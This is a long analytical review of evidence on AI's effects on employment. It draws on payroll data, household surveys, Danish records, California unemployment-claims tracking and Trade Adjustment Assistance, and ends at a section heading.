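The choice of firms may be part of the reason. The sample includes only firms that survived and stayed with ADP for five and a half years, and their employment grew by 6.3 per cent while total US payroll employment grew by 3.1 per cent. They are also larger than average, and very few have under ten employees. A young designer who leaves an established agency for a start-up would probably drop out of the sample. The pattern remained when the economists let firms enter and leave the sample, though ADP's clients still include few new small businesses. Other researchers cannot check the underlying records, which belong to ADP. ADP also helps to fund the Stanford lab and can review the paper to protect confidential information.

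### Government records point the same way

Employer records held by the government also cover firms that are not ADP clients. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses them to compare industries within states. In the most exposed fifth of state-industry groups, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by a statistically adjusted 12 per cent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. The fall came mainly from reduced hiring and appears in most sectors.

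These records classify people by industry, so a hospital's nurses and its billing clerks get the same exposure score. The agreement with ADP is still valuable because the two studies cover different firms and measure exposure differently. Tucker also estimates that up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment may be due to monetary policy, a larger share than the ADP control for interest rates implied. However, the rapid fall in hiring does not fit an interest-rate explanation.

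Hiring in Tucker's data dropped as soon as ChatGPT appeared, but hardly any employer could have reorganised its work around a chatbot within a few months. Some firms may have paused recruitment in anticipation, though a drop this fast could also have causes unrelated to AI. Tucker finds some evidence of earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic, and the ADP data show a similar pattern.

*Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, by Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, uses twelve-month averages of CPS data to reduce noise. The share of people aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4 per cent in November 2022 to 15.5 per cent in September 2025. Young workers in those occupations did not become more likely to move into unemployment, but the chance that someone entering the labour force would find such a job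 in the first month fell by more than 3 percentage points from its peak in November 2023.

People of that age make up about 9 per cent of the labour force. If everyone accounting for the 0.9-point decline had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by 0.9 × 0.09, or about 0.1 percentage points. Even a serious problem for new graduates would therefore barely change the national rate.

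### A monthly public indicator

In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched public dashboards that update the ADP results every month. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*, the June 2026 bulletin from ADP, put employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs 4.3 per cent below a year earlier. *Canaries Dashboard* put the fall in July at 3 per cent, and July was the 34th month in a row with a year-on-year decline. These figures appear much sooner than estimates of the jobs lost to Chinese imports, which took about a decade.

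The dashboard shows changes within a large group of firms, and the lab describes the results as correlations. Employment in its comparison groups can also change for unrelated reasons. Over the latest year, young women's employment fell by 5.4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, but it also fell by 3.6 per cent in the least exposed fifth. Young men's employment fell by 3.1 per cent in the most exposed fifth and rose by 1.1 per cent in the least exposed. Reporting only the losses in exposed jobs would miss the weakness elsewhere in the market for young women.

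The dashboard uses firms with five years of records and moves that window forward each month. Unless the lab changes the method, the window will no longer include November 2022 once the data for November 2027 arrive. The lab plans to expand and reweight the sample, which could solve this problem and make the results more representative.

### What payroll records reveal about displacement

The ADP study shows little sign of displacement. Most of the young people who make up the 19 per cent shortfall never had the missing jobs, so unemployment statistics may not link their difficulties to exposed occupations. Atkinson and Yamco point out that the CPS records an unemployed person's last occupation, so a computer science graduate who can't find programming work and last worked in a café counts as an unemployed café worker.

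The study is weaker evidence that AI has displaced nobody, because it counts quits and layoffs together as separations, and Americans have been quitting less. If annual quits fell from 25 to 18 per 100 workers while layoffs rose from 5 to 8, separations would still fall from 30 to 26. The Dallas finding that young workers in exposed occupations are not entering unemployment more often makes a hidden rise in layoffs less likely for them, but it comes from a small survey.

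The main sample keeps only firms with records in every month, so it also leaves out firms that closed, even though closures are among the clearest causes of displacement. The study counts jobs at firms without following the people who leave them, so its data do not distinguish a claims clerk who found a better job within a week from one who is still out of work two years later. Measuring layoffs directly requires other records, such as unemployment insurance claims.

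## National surveys and Danish records: what finding no effect rules out

ADP's payroll records cover only firms that use its services, while the Current Population Survey (CPS) samples about 60,000 households a month from across the country. Most researchers who have used the CPS to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI found no clear difference in total employment or unemployment. A study comparing Danish workers who do and don't use AI chatbots found none either. These results could mean that AI has displaced hardly anyone, or that the data are too noisy to show the people it has displaced. To tell which, researchers have to work out how large a loss would need to be to show up in the data.

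### The Budget Lab's tracker

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, has been checking the CPS for effects of AI since 2025. Its first report, written with a Brookings researcher, looked at the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs at scale, as Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains, fewer people should be working in the jobs at greatest risk. The usual yardstick for such changes is the dissimilarity index:

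index = ½ × Σₒ |share of occupation *o* now − its share at the start|

Suppose clerks fall from 30 to 28 per cent of all workers, carers rise from 20 to 22 per cent, and everyone else stays at 50 per cent. The index is ½ × (2 + 2 + 0) = 2, so 2 per cent of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

The mix of American jobs changed slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than in earlier periods, but the change had sped up before AI was widespread at work, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). The Yale Budget Lab also found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had barely moved, and that the unemployed were not increasingly people from exposed jobs, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* The lab's newest update, dated 14 October 2026, again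 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, as EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports.

This tracker would detect a large upheaval, but it is much less sensitive to losses in a small group. If young people in exposed occupations make up 4 per cent of all workers and lose a tenth of their jobs, the index moves by about 0.4 points, which looks like ordinary turnover. The index does not move if employment falls by the same proportion in every occupation.

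### Unemployment among the most exposed workers

Massenkoff and McCrory, who devised the observed exposure score at Anthropic, used the CPS to study unemployment instead. They reasoned that an unemployed person wants a job and has not found one, whereas a fall in vacancies in one occupation may come with a rise in a related one. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 per cent whose score is zero. Before ChatGPT came out, the exposed workers earned 47 per cent more on average and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree.

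They therefore used a difference-in-differences comparison, which measures how the gap between two groups changes and so removes any constant difference between them. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment among the exposed workers has risen slightly relative to the others, but the increase is too small to distinguish from zero. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Jobs* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from the same survey, finding that unemployment rose less in the more exposed occupations. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* notes that this finding broadly held with other exposure scores.

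Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their comparison would detect a relative rise in unemployment of about one percentage point. It would therefore detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" that doubled the exposed group's unemployment rate from 3 to 6 per cent. It would also detect the loss of every job in the most exposed tenth of the workforce, which would raise that group's rate to 43 per cent.

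Slower job losses could go unseen in unemployment figures, which count the people out of work at a given time rather than everyone who has lost a job. Suppose AI eliminates 10,000 jobs a month and 45 per cent of unemployed people leave unemployment each month, some for a new job and others out of the labour force. The number of displaced workers who are unemployed levels off at about 22,000 (10,000 ÷ 0.45), while total job losses reach 380,000 after 38 months.

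Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, made this kind of calculation for the period since ChatGPT's release, and also allowed for people who lose a job without ever becoming unemployed. On their assumptions, only 2.8 per cent of the jobs lost so far would show up as unemployment in an average month. A one-point unemployment gap would then mean that the exposed group had lost about a third of its jobs (1 ÷ 2.8 = 0.36). On this calculation, a flat unemployment gap is much weaker evidence against gradual displacement, although more of the job losses would show up in a deep slump, when people take longer to find work.

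When Meng and Chen repeated the comparison with data through January 2026, the exposed group's unemployment had risen by 0.21 points relative to the others, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.15 to +0.58. The same calculation for November 2015 to January 2019, before generative AI existed, gave a slightly larger rise, 0.31 points, so ordinary events can produce a gap of this size.

Massenkoff and McCrory did find tentative signs of weaker hiring among people aged 22 to 25. This group's unemployment rate in exposed occupations was flat, but after ChatGPT's release the rate at which they started jobs in those occupations averaged 14 per cent below its 2022 level. The drop was barely statistically significant and did not appear among older workers. Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken other jobs or gone back to college.

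### Denmark: comparing users with non-users

All of these comparisons group workers by occupation, whether or not the workers use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked workers directly about their AI use. With Statistics Denmark, they invited 115,000 people in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks, accountants and teachers, to complete a survey in late 2024. They linked answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation through December 2024.

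They then compared how users and non-users fared before and after chatbots arrived. The estimates for earnings, hours and hourly wages all centred on zero, and the confidence intervals excluded average effects larger than 2 per cent. The result held for daily users and for people who reported large productivity gains. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), had excluded effects larger than 1 per cent.

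Chatbots did change people's work. Most users (85 per cent) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17 per cent of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, such as checking AI output, compared with 8 per cent elsewhere. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's, but they were too few to raise the average.

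Comparing workplaces is the better test of displacement because it uses records of hiring and separations. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not differ from the rest in employment, total pay, or jobs created or eliminated. Denmark has the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in American payroll data, but workplaces that had adopted chatbots did not account for it.

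### What goes wrong when firms choose to adopt

Comparing users with non-users avoids the main weakness of exposure scores. If higher interest rates hurt accountancy firms, they hurt accountants who use chatbots and those who don't, so comparing the two groups removes the effect. An exposure score is the same for all accountants, so it can't separate the effect of interest rates from that of AI.

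Using adoption data introduces selection bias, because adopters are not a random group. Dominski, Boes and Lee avoid such data for this reason in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*. Whether people use AI depends partly on their employer's policies and the state of the labour market, which also affect jobs directly. Suppose one firm planned to expand its staff by 5 per cent and bought chatbots as part of the plan, while a rival had no plans to grow and bought none. If AI then eliminates 5 per cent of the first firm's jobs, both firms end up roughly where they began, and a researcher finds no effect. If a struggling firm buys AI to cut costs, the error runs the other way, and job losses caused by the firm's difficulties are attributed to AI. Difference-in-differences removes lasting differences between firms, but it can't remove the effects of plans that begin at the same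 time as AI use. Meng and Chen cite a 2026 study by Baird and co-authors that linked firms' use of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, with more entry-level hiring of software engineers. Copilot may have made junior engineers more useful, or growing firms may have been more likely to buy it.

In Danish workplaces that neither encouraged nor provided chatbots, about 40 per cent of workers had still used one at work, and 7 per cent did so daily. A comparison of these workplaces with adopters is therefore between less and more AI use, which makes any true effect look smaller.

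Competition causes a third problem. If a design agency uses AI to cut its prices and takes customers from a rival that hasn't adopted it, the job losses occur at the rival. Adopting AI would then look harmless or even good for employment. Comparing firms therefore has the same missing intercept problem as comparing regions.

These weaknesses limit how far the Danish result can rule out AI as a cause of the decline in young people's jobs. It is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that employers adopt chatbots and then stop hiring juniors, but weaker evidence against the possibility that firms are holding back on hiring because they expect AI to improve, which they can do without adopting it.

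### If every saved hour became a lost job

Meng and Chen ask how much job loss could have occurred even though American studies found no effect. They start from a survey in which employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for 4.1 per cent of their working hours in late 2024 and up to 6.3 per cent by mid-2026. These workers reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their hours. The time saved was roughly 0.35 of the time used, so an hour of work with AI saves a little over 20 minutes.

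The most direct route from saved time to lost jobs is for employers to keep output the same and cut staff. If 100 people each save 2 per cent of their time, 98 can do the work. Meng and Chen call this benchmark "full conversion". They describe an occupation's response to AI with one number, *q*:

change in log employment = −*q* × share of working time done with AI

For the dates in the Budget Lab comparison, workers report saving time equal to 36 per cent of the time they spend using AI, so full conversion corresponds to a *q* of 0.36. At that value, employment falls by about 3.6 per cent in an occupation where people use AI for 10 per cent of their time.

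To see which values of *q* fit the evidence, Meng and Chen used CPS data from early 2022 to early 2026 to recreate the Budget Lab's comparison of more and less exposed occupations. Employment in the exposed group grew by 1.3 per cent more than in the comparison group, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.0 per cent less to 7.6 per cent more.

Their assumptions imply that the exposed group spent about 12.8 percentage points more of its working time using AI. Under full conversion, its employment should have fallen behind by 12.8 × 0.36, or about 4.6 per cent, which lies inside the interval. The largest loss in the interval, 5.0 per cent, corresponds to a *q* of 5.0 ÷ 12.8, or 0.39, so the survey rules out only responses stronger than 0.39. It would have ruled out full conversion if this upper bound had been below 0.36.

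The table gives the results for this and three other comparisons. Chandar, one of the economists who wrote the ADP study, published a CPS analysis in 2025 that grouped occupations by GPT-4's ratings. Meng and Chen used the employer survey, a separate government source, to relate employment growth to observed exposure across 686 occupations.

| Comparison | Estimated difference in employment growth (per cent) | 95 per cent interval | Upper bound on *q* | Full conversion |
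|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab groups, 2022–26 | +1.3 | −5.0 to +7.6 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Same, with the 2015–19 trend removed | +1.6 | −4.9 to +8.2 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Chandar's groups, 2022–25 | +0.6 | −4.9 to +6.3 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Employer survey, 2022–25 (per standard deviation of exposure) | −0.7 | −2.2 to +0.8 | 0.54–0.63 | 0.35 |

None of them excludes full conversion, but the bound in the second row is close to the benchmark. An earlier calculation with 499 simulated samples had put that bound just below the benchmark, which excluded full conversion. When Meng and Chen raised the number of samples to almost two million, the bound no longer excluded it.

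The result doesn't mean that full conversion happened. In the three CPS comparisons, the best single estimate is that exposed occupations grew slightly faster, but a loss of 2.2 per cent remains possible. Applied to the roughly 160 million Americans with jobs, that is 3.5 million jobs. A null result from the CPS is therefore compatible with job losses on the scale of the China shock, which the industry study put at 2.4 million.

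### What the calculation assumes

The main calculation's weakest assumption is that AI hours rise in proportion to observed exposure, so that an occupation with twice the score uses AI for twice as much of its time. Survey data for 22 broad occupational groups suggest a much flatter relationship, with a slope of about 0.23 where proportionality would give 1. If that slope applied to individual occupations, the share of time spent using AI would have been only about 3 points higher in the exposed group than in the comparison group. Full conversion would then have produced an employment gap of about 1 per cent, which is too small to detect with an interval more than 12 points wide. Meng and Chen warn that averages for broad groups can't establish the pattern for individual occupations, and the slope's margin of error runs from −0.09 to 0.56. Still, the null results would exclude full conversion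 only if the slope were above 1.10, and the available data suggest a much lower one.

Other assumptions could bias the estimate in either direction. It assumes that the response is the same in every occupation and that nothing else affecting exposed occupations changed over the period. Workers displaced from exposed jobs who move into unexposed ones widen the measured gap beyond the true loss. Respondents may misjudge how much time they save, and their answers probably miss much of the AI that runs unattended inside a company's software. Meng and Chen list several choices they made after seeing the results, including which occupations to keep.

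Job losses could exceed full conversion, because displaced workers spend less and other local jobs can disappear too, as they did in areas that gained robots. But full conversion is not the most likely outcome, since Danish workers mostly put the time they saved into other tasks, and lower costs can bring in more business.

Larger samples would narrow the range. In the employer survey, the standard error would have to shrink by 51 to 64 per cent before the result could exclude full conversion. But greater precision isn't enough if nobody knows how much AI people in each occupation use. Meng and Chen recommend that trackers publish AI hours by occupation alongside employment, show how those hours vary with exposure, and release the weights behind their comparisons.

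The Danish study shows how much such data help. Meng and Chen estimate that chatbot use was about 35 percentage points more common at workplaces that encouraged it. If each user saved 3 per cent of their time, these workplaces saved about 1 per cent more working time than others. The Danish interval excludes a fall of more than 0.33 percentage points in young people's share of their staff. A fall of that size would mean losing about 0.36 per cent of the workplace's jobs, if all the lost jobs had belonged to young people. So at most about a third of the saved time became lost jobs for young workers. This null result does exclude the possibility that all of it did, at least for firms that adopted chatbots and for the period up to the end of 2024. The calculation assumes that the extra users saved as much time as the average user. With a smaller difference in use, the limit rises to about 40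 per cent.

### A decline among workers under 30 in the same survey

*Advancing AI Capabilities* also uses the CPS, but its November 2026 version, with data to June 2026, reports a clear decline. Dominski, Boes and Lee compared employment in the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026. The number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 per cent for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's exposure. One standard deviation is 12 points on their 100-point scale, roughly the gap between the average clerical occupation and the average computer occupation. The standard error was about 2 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The same comparison for the years before ChatGPT showed a fall of only 0.7 per cent, well within the margin of error.

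This result differs from the other CPS results mainly because it separates young workers from everyone else. For workers of all ages, the estimated change in employment was −1.9 per cent, with an interval from about −4.7 to +1.0, which is a null result like the Budget Lab's. Workers under 30 hold about a quarter of the jobs, so an 8 per cent decline among them lowers employment across all ages by about 2 per cent. That is enough to account for the whole all-ages estimate, which is too imprecise to distinguish a decline of this size from zero.

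The result also depends on which outcome is measured. Unemployment among young workers in the exposed occupations did not rise, but that figure leaves out people who had never worked in them. When the economists followed the same people from month to month, they found that fewer young people without a degree were entering exposed occupations from non-employment, and that those already there were no more likely to leave. Slower hiring would produce both this fall in employment and Massenkoff and McCrory's flat unemployment gap.

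Timing explains some of the difference. Three-year comparisons ending in 2025 show a decline of only 3 to 5 per cent, and the 8 per cent figure depends on the two quarters in 2026. Studies whose data stop earlier would have had a smaller decline to detect. Part of the recent acceleration could also be noise or the result of some other change in early 2026, and two quarters of data are too few to tell.

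The choice of exposure score makes little difference to the estimate. Replacing the economists' own score with the measure that Eloundou and colleagues built from GPT-4's ratings in 2023 gives a fall of about 10 per cent. Remote work matters more. Controlling for the share of people in each occupation who work from home, and for the change in that share, cuts the estimate to 4.7 per cent and leaves it only weakly significant. About two-fifths of the estimate comes from the less exposed comparison occupations, such as nursing, where young people's employment held up or grew.

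Office and administrative jobs account for 42 per cent of the estimated decline, and customer service representatives alone for about a quarter. Computer and mathematical occupations, which have drawn more public attention, account for 2 per cent. Young people without a degree lost most, at about 10 per cent, while the estimate for young graduates was smaller and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. That fits with *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), which found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in CPS data through August 2026. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking added nearly two points to the rate, but the summer of 2026 still did not stand out.

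Among college graduates of all ages in the exposed occupations, however, unemployment rose by about half a percentage point, and this group includes people who lost or left a job. The number of graduates aged 30 to 49 working in these occupations also grew, so the rise may reflect more movement in and out of jobs. It is still the study's only result that could indicate displacement as well as slower hiring.

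Dominski, Boes and Lee do not claim that AI caused the decline among young workers. Meng and Chen point out that young people in the same kinds of jobs also saw declines during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, when chatbots could not have been responsible. The Danish method could test the AI explanation, but the Danish records stop in December 2024, before most of the decline in the American survey. Using 2026 records to repeat the comparison of workplaces would show whether the firms that adopted AI are now the ones hiring fewer young people.

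## Unemployment claims as a monthly signal: California's tracker

Layoffs are hard to separate from quits and slower hiring in payroll records and household surveys. Unemployment insurance (UI) claims identify layoffs more clearly because only laid-off workers can collect benefits. In June 2026 the California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, and the state's Employment Development Department launched the California AI-Unemployment Tracker, which sorts claims by how exposed each claimant's last job was to AI. It is the closest thing in the United States to official monthly tracking of AI-related layoffs. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and the first results.

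### From a claim form to an exposure group

Claimants pick their last occupation from a drop-down list. Nobody verifies the choice, according to the California Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market*. The lab then gives the occupation two exposure scores. One is Eloundou and colleagues' beta, the tracker's measure of potential exposure. The other is the share of conversations with Claude in December 2024 and January 2025 that involved the occupation's tasks.

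The correlation between the two scores is only 0.55. For example, computer programmers and data-entry keyers both have a beta of about 0.9, but programmers' tasks made up 6.16 per cent of Claude use and data-entry keyers' tasks made up 0.02 per cent. The lab got the same main results when it used Massenkoff and McCrory's newer measure of observed exposure instead.

The claims system uses an older and coarser list of occupations than the scores do, so the lab has to average:

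score of a claims code = Σ (occupation's share of the code's employment × occupation's score)

Hyman and colleagues give the example of code 219, "Computing and Account-Recording Occupations". It covers bookkeepers, with a beta of 0.80, and general office clerks, with 0.58, but also stock clerks and order fillers, with 0.18. The code's average is 0.53. The tracker counts the top quarter of scores, 0.49 or more, as high exposure, so it puts everyone who files under this code in the high group. Stock clerks are about a fifth of the code's workforce and would be in the middle group on their own score. Layoffs in shops and warehouses can therefore show up as claims from highly exposed workers.

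Occupations in the bottom quarter of scores, including heavy truck drivers and nursing assistants, form the low group. Each month the lab publishes the number and share of initial claims from each group, with breakdowns by age, education, industry and region. The figures for October 2026 came out on 12 November.

Each initial claim marks a separate job loss, so researchers can add claims up over months, which they cannot do with the unemployment rate.

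### No statewide surge

Claims from the three groups moved roughly in parallel from 2019 to May 2026, leaving aside the pandemic. Occupations with high potential exposure accounted for 27.8 per cent of claims in 2017–19 and 30.3 per cent in 2023–25. Hyman and his co-authors found no statistically significant increase, but the change is not trivial. Claims from highly exposed occupations grew by 13 per cent relative to all other claims:

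(30.3 ÷ 69.7) ÷ (27.8 ÷ 72.2) = 1.13

This could have happened without any rise in layoff risk, because the tracker counts claims without dividing them by the number of people in each kind of job. If more Californians worked in offices in the second period, more claims would come from offices too.

According to the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), claims from occupations with high potential exposure fell by 1.3 per cent in October, the latest month reported, from about 50,500 to 49,800. By the Claude measure they fell by 2.0 per cent, from about 65,800 to 64,500. Both changes are within the range of recent fluctuations.

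These figures are three-month averages, adjusted for the time of year. In September the unadjusted count on the Claude measure fell by 9.1 per cent, while adjusted claims rose slightly. Averaging reduces noise but also delays the signal, since a jump of 3,000 claims adds only 1,000 to the average in its first month.

### Graduates, the Bay Area and technology firms

Claims did rise in some groups. In November 2022, about 13,000 people with bachelor's degrees filed claims from highly exposed occupations. The monthly figure passed 22,000 in July 2023 and was about 16,000 in May 2026. The July peak exaggerates the increase because claims tend to be high in summer, but the later figures are also above 2019 levels. Claims from graduates in occupations with low exposure rose less. However, claims from the two groups were already following different trends before ChatGPT came out, and Hyman and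 colleagues caution that this makes it harder to attribute the difference to AI.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed workers rose by more than half after ChatGPT's release and then stayed high relative to the rest of California. Hyman and his co-authors consider this some of their best evidence, because highly exposed claims in the two areas had not been diverging beforehand. A long-running regional difference is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, but a shock to the Bay Area's technology companies in 2022 and 2023, such as the reversal of their pandemic over-hiring, still could. The average exposure of Bay Area claimants had also started to rise several months before ChatGPT appeared.

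Claims from exposed workers also jumped in two industries that employ many technology workers, information and professional services. The California Policy Lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026) reports that claims in information have since returned to their earlier level. A temporary correction explains this rise and fall better than AI does, because AI tools kept improving while claims fell. Claims in professional services have stayed high, so an AI effect is more plausible there.

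Because all these comparisons use one number per group per month, they have no standard errors, and readers can't tell how much of a gap is due to chance.

### Claims were rising before ChatGPT

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used nationwide claims records from January 2015 to October 2025. Their source is a monthly federal report that counts the people drawing benefits in each state by broad occupational group. Unlike the tracker, they compare claimants with employment:

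unemployment risk = 4C ÷ (4C + E)

C is the number of claimants in one week of the month, and E is the number of people employed in the same occupational group. The factor of 4 scales the weekly count up to a month. With 1,000 claimants and 96,000 employees, the risk is 4,000 ÷ (4,000 + 96,000), or 4 per cent. Most people claim for several weeks running, so the formula probably counts many of them more than once and overstates the level of risk. The overstatement matters less for changes over time.

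Risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release in November, and levelled off afterwards. The year 2022 was also an unusually good one for these workers, as the averages show:

| Average unemployment risk (per cent) | 2015–19 | 2022 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.8 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Business and financial | 3.1 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Office and administrative | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
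| Construction | 11.8 | 8.4 | 8.8 |

Risk in computer occupations rose by 87 per cent relative to 2022, but by about 19 per cent relative to 2015–19. Risk in office and business occupations fell relative to 2015–19. The tracker's charts also start from a national low point, with November 2022 set to 100, so its comparisons with 2019 are more informative.

Frank and colleagues used a statistical procedure to find breaks, or dates when the average level of a series shifts. It found one in April 2022 for every exposure group and none in November. The procedure did not allow two breaks within 12 months of each other, so after placing one in April, it could not place another in November, when ChatGPT launched. This weakens the evidence against a shift at the launch.

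Their test of interest rates is more useful. In one of their models, the gap between a fully exposed occupation and an unexposed one depends on the Federal Reserve's interest rate, *r*, in per cent:

log₁₀(exposed risk ÷ unexposed risk) = −0.467 + 0.075 × *r*

At an interest rate of zero, the exposed occupation's risk is 66 per cent lower, but at 5 per cent it is only 19 per cent lower. This change accounts for most of the deterioration without any role for AI. A model without this link shows a large and significant worsening for exposed occupations after ChatGPT, but the effect disappears when the link is added. However, the interest rate exceeded 3 per cent in only two months before ChatGPT's release, so high rates and generative AI overlap almost completely in the data, and Frank and his co-authors accept that they cannot identify the cause. Their result undermines the use of November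 2022 as a starting date for AI's effects and leaves open how much AI contributed later.

The federal data also count people who are still claiming, whereas the tracker counts new claims. If 100 people start claiming each week and each claims for 10 weeks, there are 1,000 claimants at any time. If they take 15 weeks to find work, there are 1,500, even though layoffs haven't increased. Slower hiring could therefore explain part of the rise in risk.

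California is largely missing from the national records. It reported no claimants in computer and mathematical occupations in 48 of the 70 months from January 2020 because of a failure to match job codes. In the available data, California is one of a few states, along with Washington and Alaska, where unemployment risk in computer jobs rose after ChatGPT's release. The tracker is a better source for California, though it doesn't measure risk per worker.

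### Testing the tracker on six known layoffs

To check whether claims respond to AI-related layoffs, Hyman and colleagues chose six large employers that had publicly linked mass layoffs to AI and cut staff between March 2024 and April 2025. They took the layoff dates from the advance notices that US law requires large employers to give before mass layoffs. Before the layoffs, workers from the six firms together filed about 100 claims a week. Claims rose sharply in the week of the layoffs and remained high for weeks, and a disproportionate number came from highly exposed occupations. After allowing for normal turnover, roughly 58 per cent of the affected employees filed within ten weeks.

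The test shows that many laid-off office workers do file claims, and file them quickly, but not that the tracker can distinguish layoffs caused by AI from other layoffs. A software company that cut the same staff because of high interest rates would produce the same spike, concentrated in the same exposed occupations. A stronger test would have included similar companies that gave other reasons for their layoffs. The researchers also largely trusted the employers' explanations, with media coverage as a check, and companies may prefer to attribute cuts to AI when the real cause is poor results or over-hiring.

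The test also does not show that such layoffs would be visible in the statewide figures, because the researchers knew which employers and weeks to look at. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas showing that employers cited AI for 142,393 announced job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or about 12,900 a month. Even if a third of them were in California and 58 per cent of those workers filed, the result would be some 2,500 extra claims a month, or 5 per cent of the high-exposure total. The unadjusted count moved by nearly that much in September alone. All of the announcements could therefore be true without a statewide surge in claims.

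### People the claims miss

A graduate who never gets a first job has no layoff to report, so the tracker cannot detect the hiring shortfall that payroll records show among young workers. Young people who lose a job often haven't earned enough to qualify for benefits. The tracker's charts also leave out claimants aged 16 to 25 because their numbers are small and noisy, although the downloadable data include them. These gaps explain why Hyman and his co-authors found no larger rise among the young, so their result does not contradict the payroll studies.

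Frank and colleagues tried to fill this gap with LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated in 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to start jobs highly exposed to AI, and the difference appeared before ChatGPT's release. Recent graduates were also less common in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests a weak job market for graduates in addition to any effect of AI.

Self-employed people, including gig workers, and people whose legal status bars them from benefits are missing too. Others don't file because they don't know about the benefit, find work quickly or leave the labour force. Well-paid workers have less reason to apply, since California pays half of previous earnings up to $450 a week, which is only 15 per cent for someone who earned $3,000 a week. Hyman and colleagues argue that exposed workers do use the system, because they file almost a third of claims, but that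 figure doesn't measure how many others lost jobs and never filed.

The tracker can also overcount displacement, because an initial claim may come from a seasonal worker whose employer will soon rehire them. Counting displacement would mean following claimants until they found lasting work.

### What a recorded reason would add

The California Policy Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about the California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) states that no existing dataset can definitively show whether AI caused a particular job loss. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* describes a state law, signed in September 2026, that will require employers to disclose in mass-layoff notices when AI or other automation is the cause. These disclosures could supply part of the missing information.

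If the state linked those notices to claims, researchers could compare claimants whose employers cited AI with claimants from the same occupation whose employers did not. The state could then measure whether workers displaced by AI claim benefits for longer, which would help it decide whether they need different support from other unemployed people.

The notices would still miss small firms and gradual cuts, because the new law leaves the size thresholds unchanged. Employers might also blame AI for ordinary cost-cutting, or not mention it for fear of bad publicity. Claims records would offer a partial check. If firms citing AI laid off the same mix of occupations as similar firms citing weak sales, the stated reason would deserve little weight.

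## Trade Adjustment Assistance: who qualified and who was reached

California will require employers to say whether AI caused a mass layoff. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which ran from 1962 to 2022, required a similar judgment about trade. It offered American workers free training and much longer income support than other unemployed people could get, but only after the government agreed that trade had caused their job losses.

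### One worker's claim

In 2016, workers who lost their jobs to trade could not apply for Trade Adjustment Assistance until a group of them, their union, their employer or a state employment agency had petitioned the Labor Department on behalf of everyone affected. An investigator then decided whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023). Workers qualified mainly if imports that competed directly with their firm's products had increased or if the firm had moved their jobs abroad. Workers at a certified firm's suppliers or downstream producers could also qualify, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2019).

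If the department certified the group, the operator could apply to the state agency for individual benefits, mainly training for a new occupation. While enrolled, the operator could draw a weekly allowance equal to the last unemployment insurance (UI) payment. UI and the allowance together could last up to 130 weeks, although the final 13 were only for people who needed them to finish a course. If the state paid $400 a week in UI for 26 weeks, the operator could collect up to $52,000, compared with at most $10,400 for a cook laid off from a local restaurant.

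Many Americans lose their health cover when they lose their job. Until it expired at the start of 2022, a tax credit covered 72.5 per cent of health insurance premiums, so a worker would have paid $275 of a $1,000 premium. Workers who looked for a job outside their local area could claim search and relocation allowances. Those aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could choose a wage supplement instead of the training allowance.

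Few participants used all the program's benefits. In fiscal year 2021, 95 per cent received employment services and case management, and 51 per cent received training. The wage supplement went to 11 per cent, and fewer than 1 per cent received a job search or relocation allowance.

### From no approvals to 1.3 million

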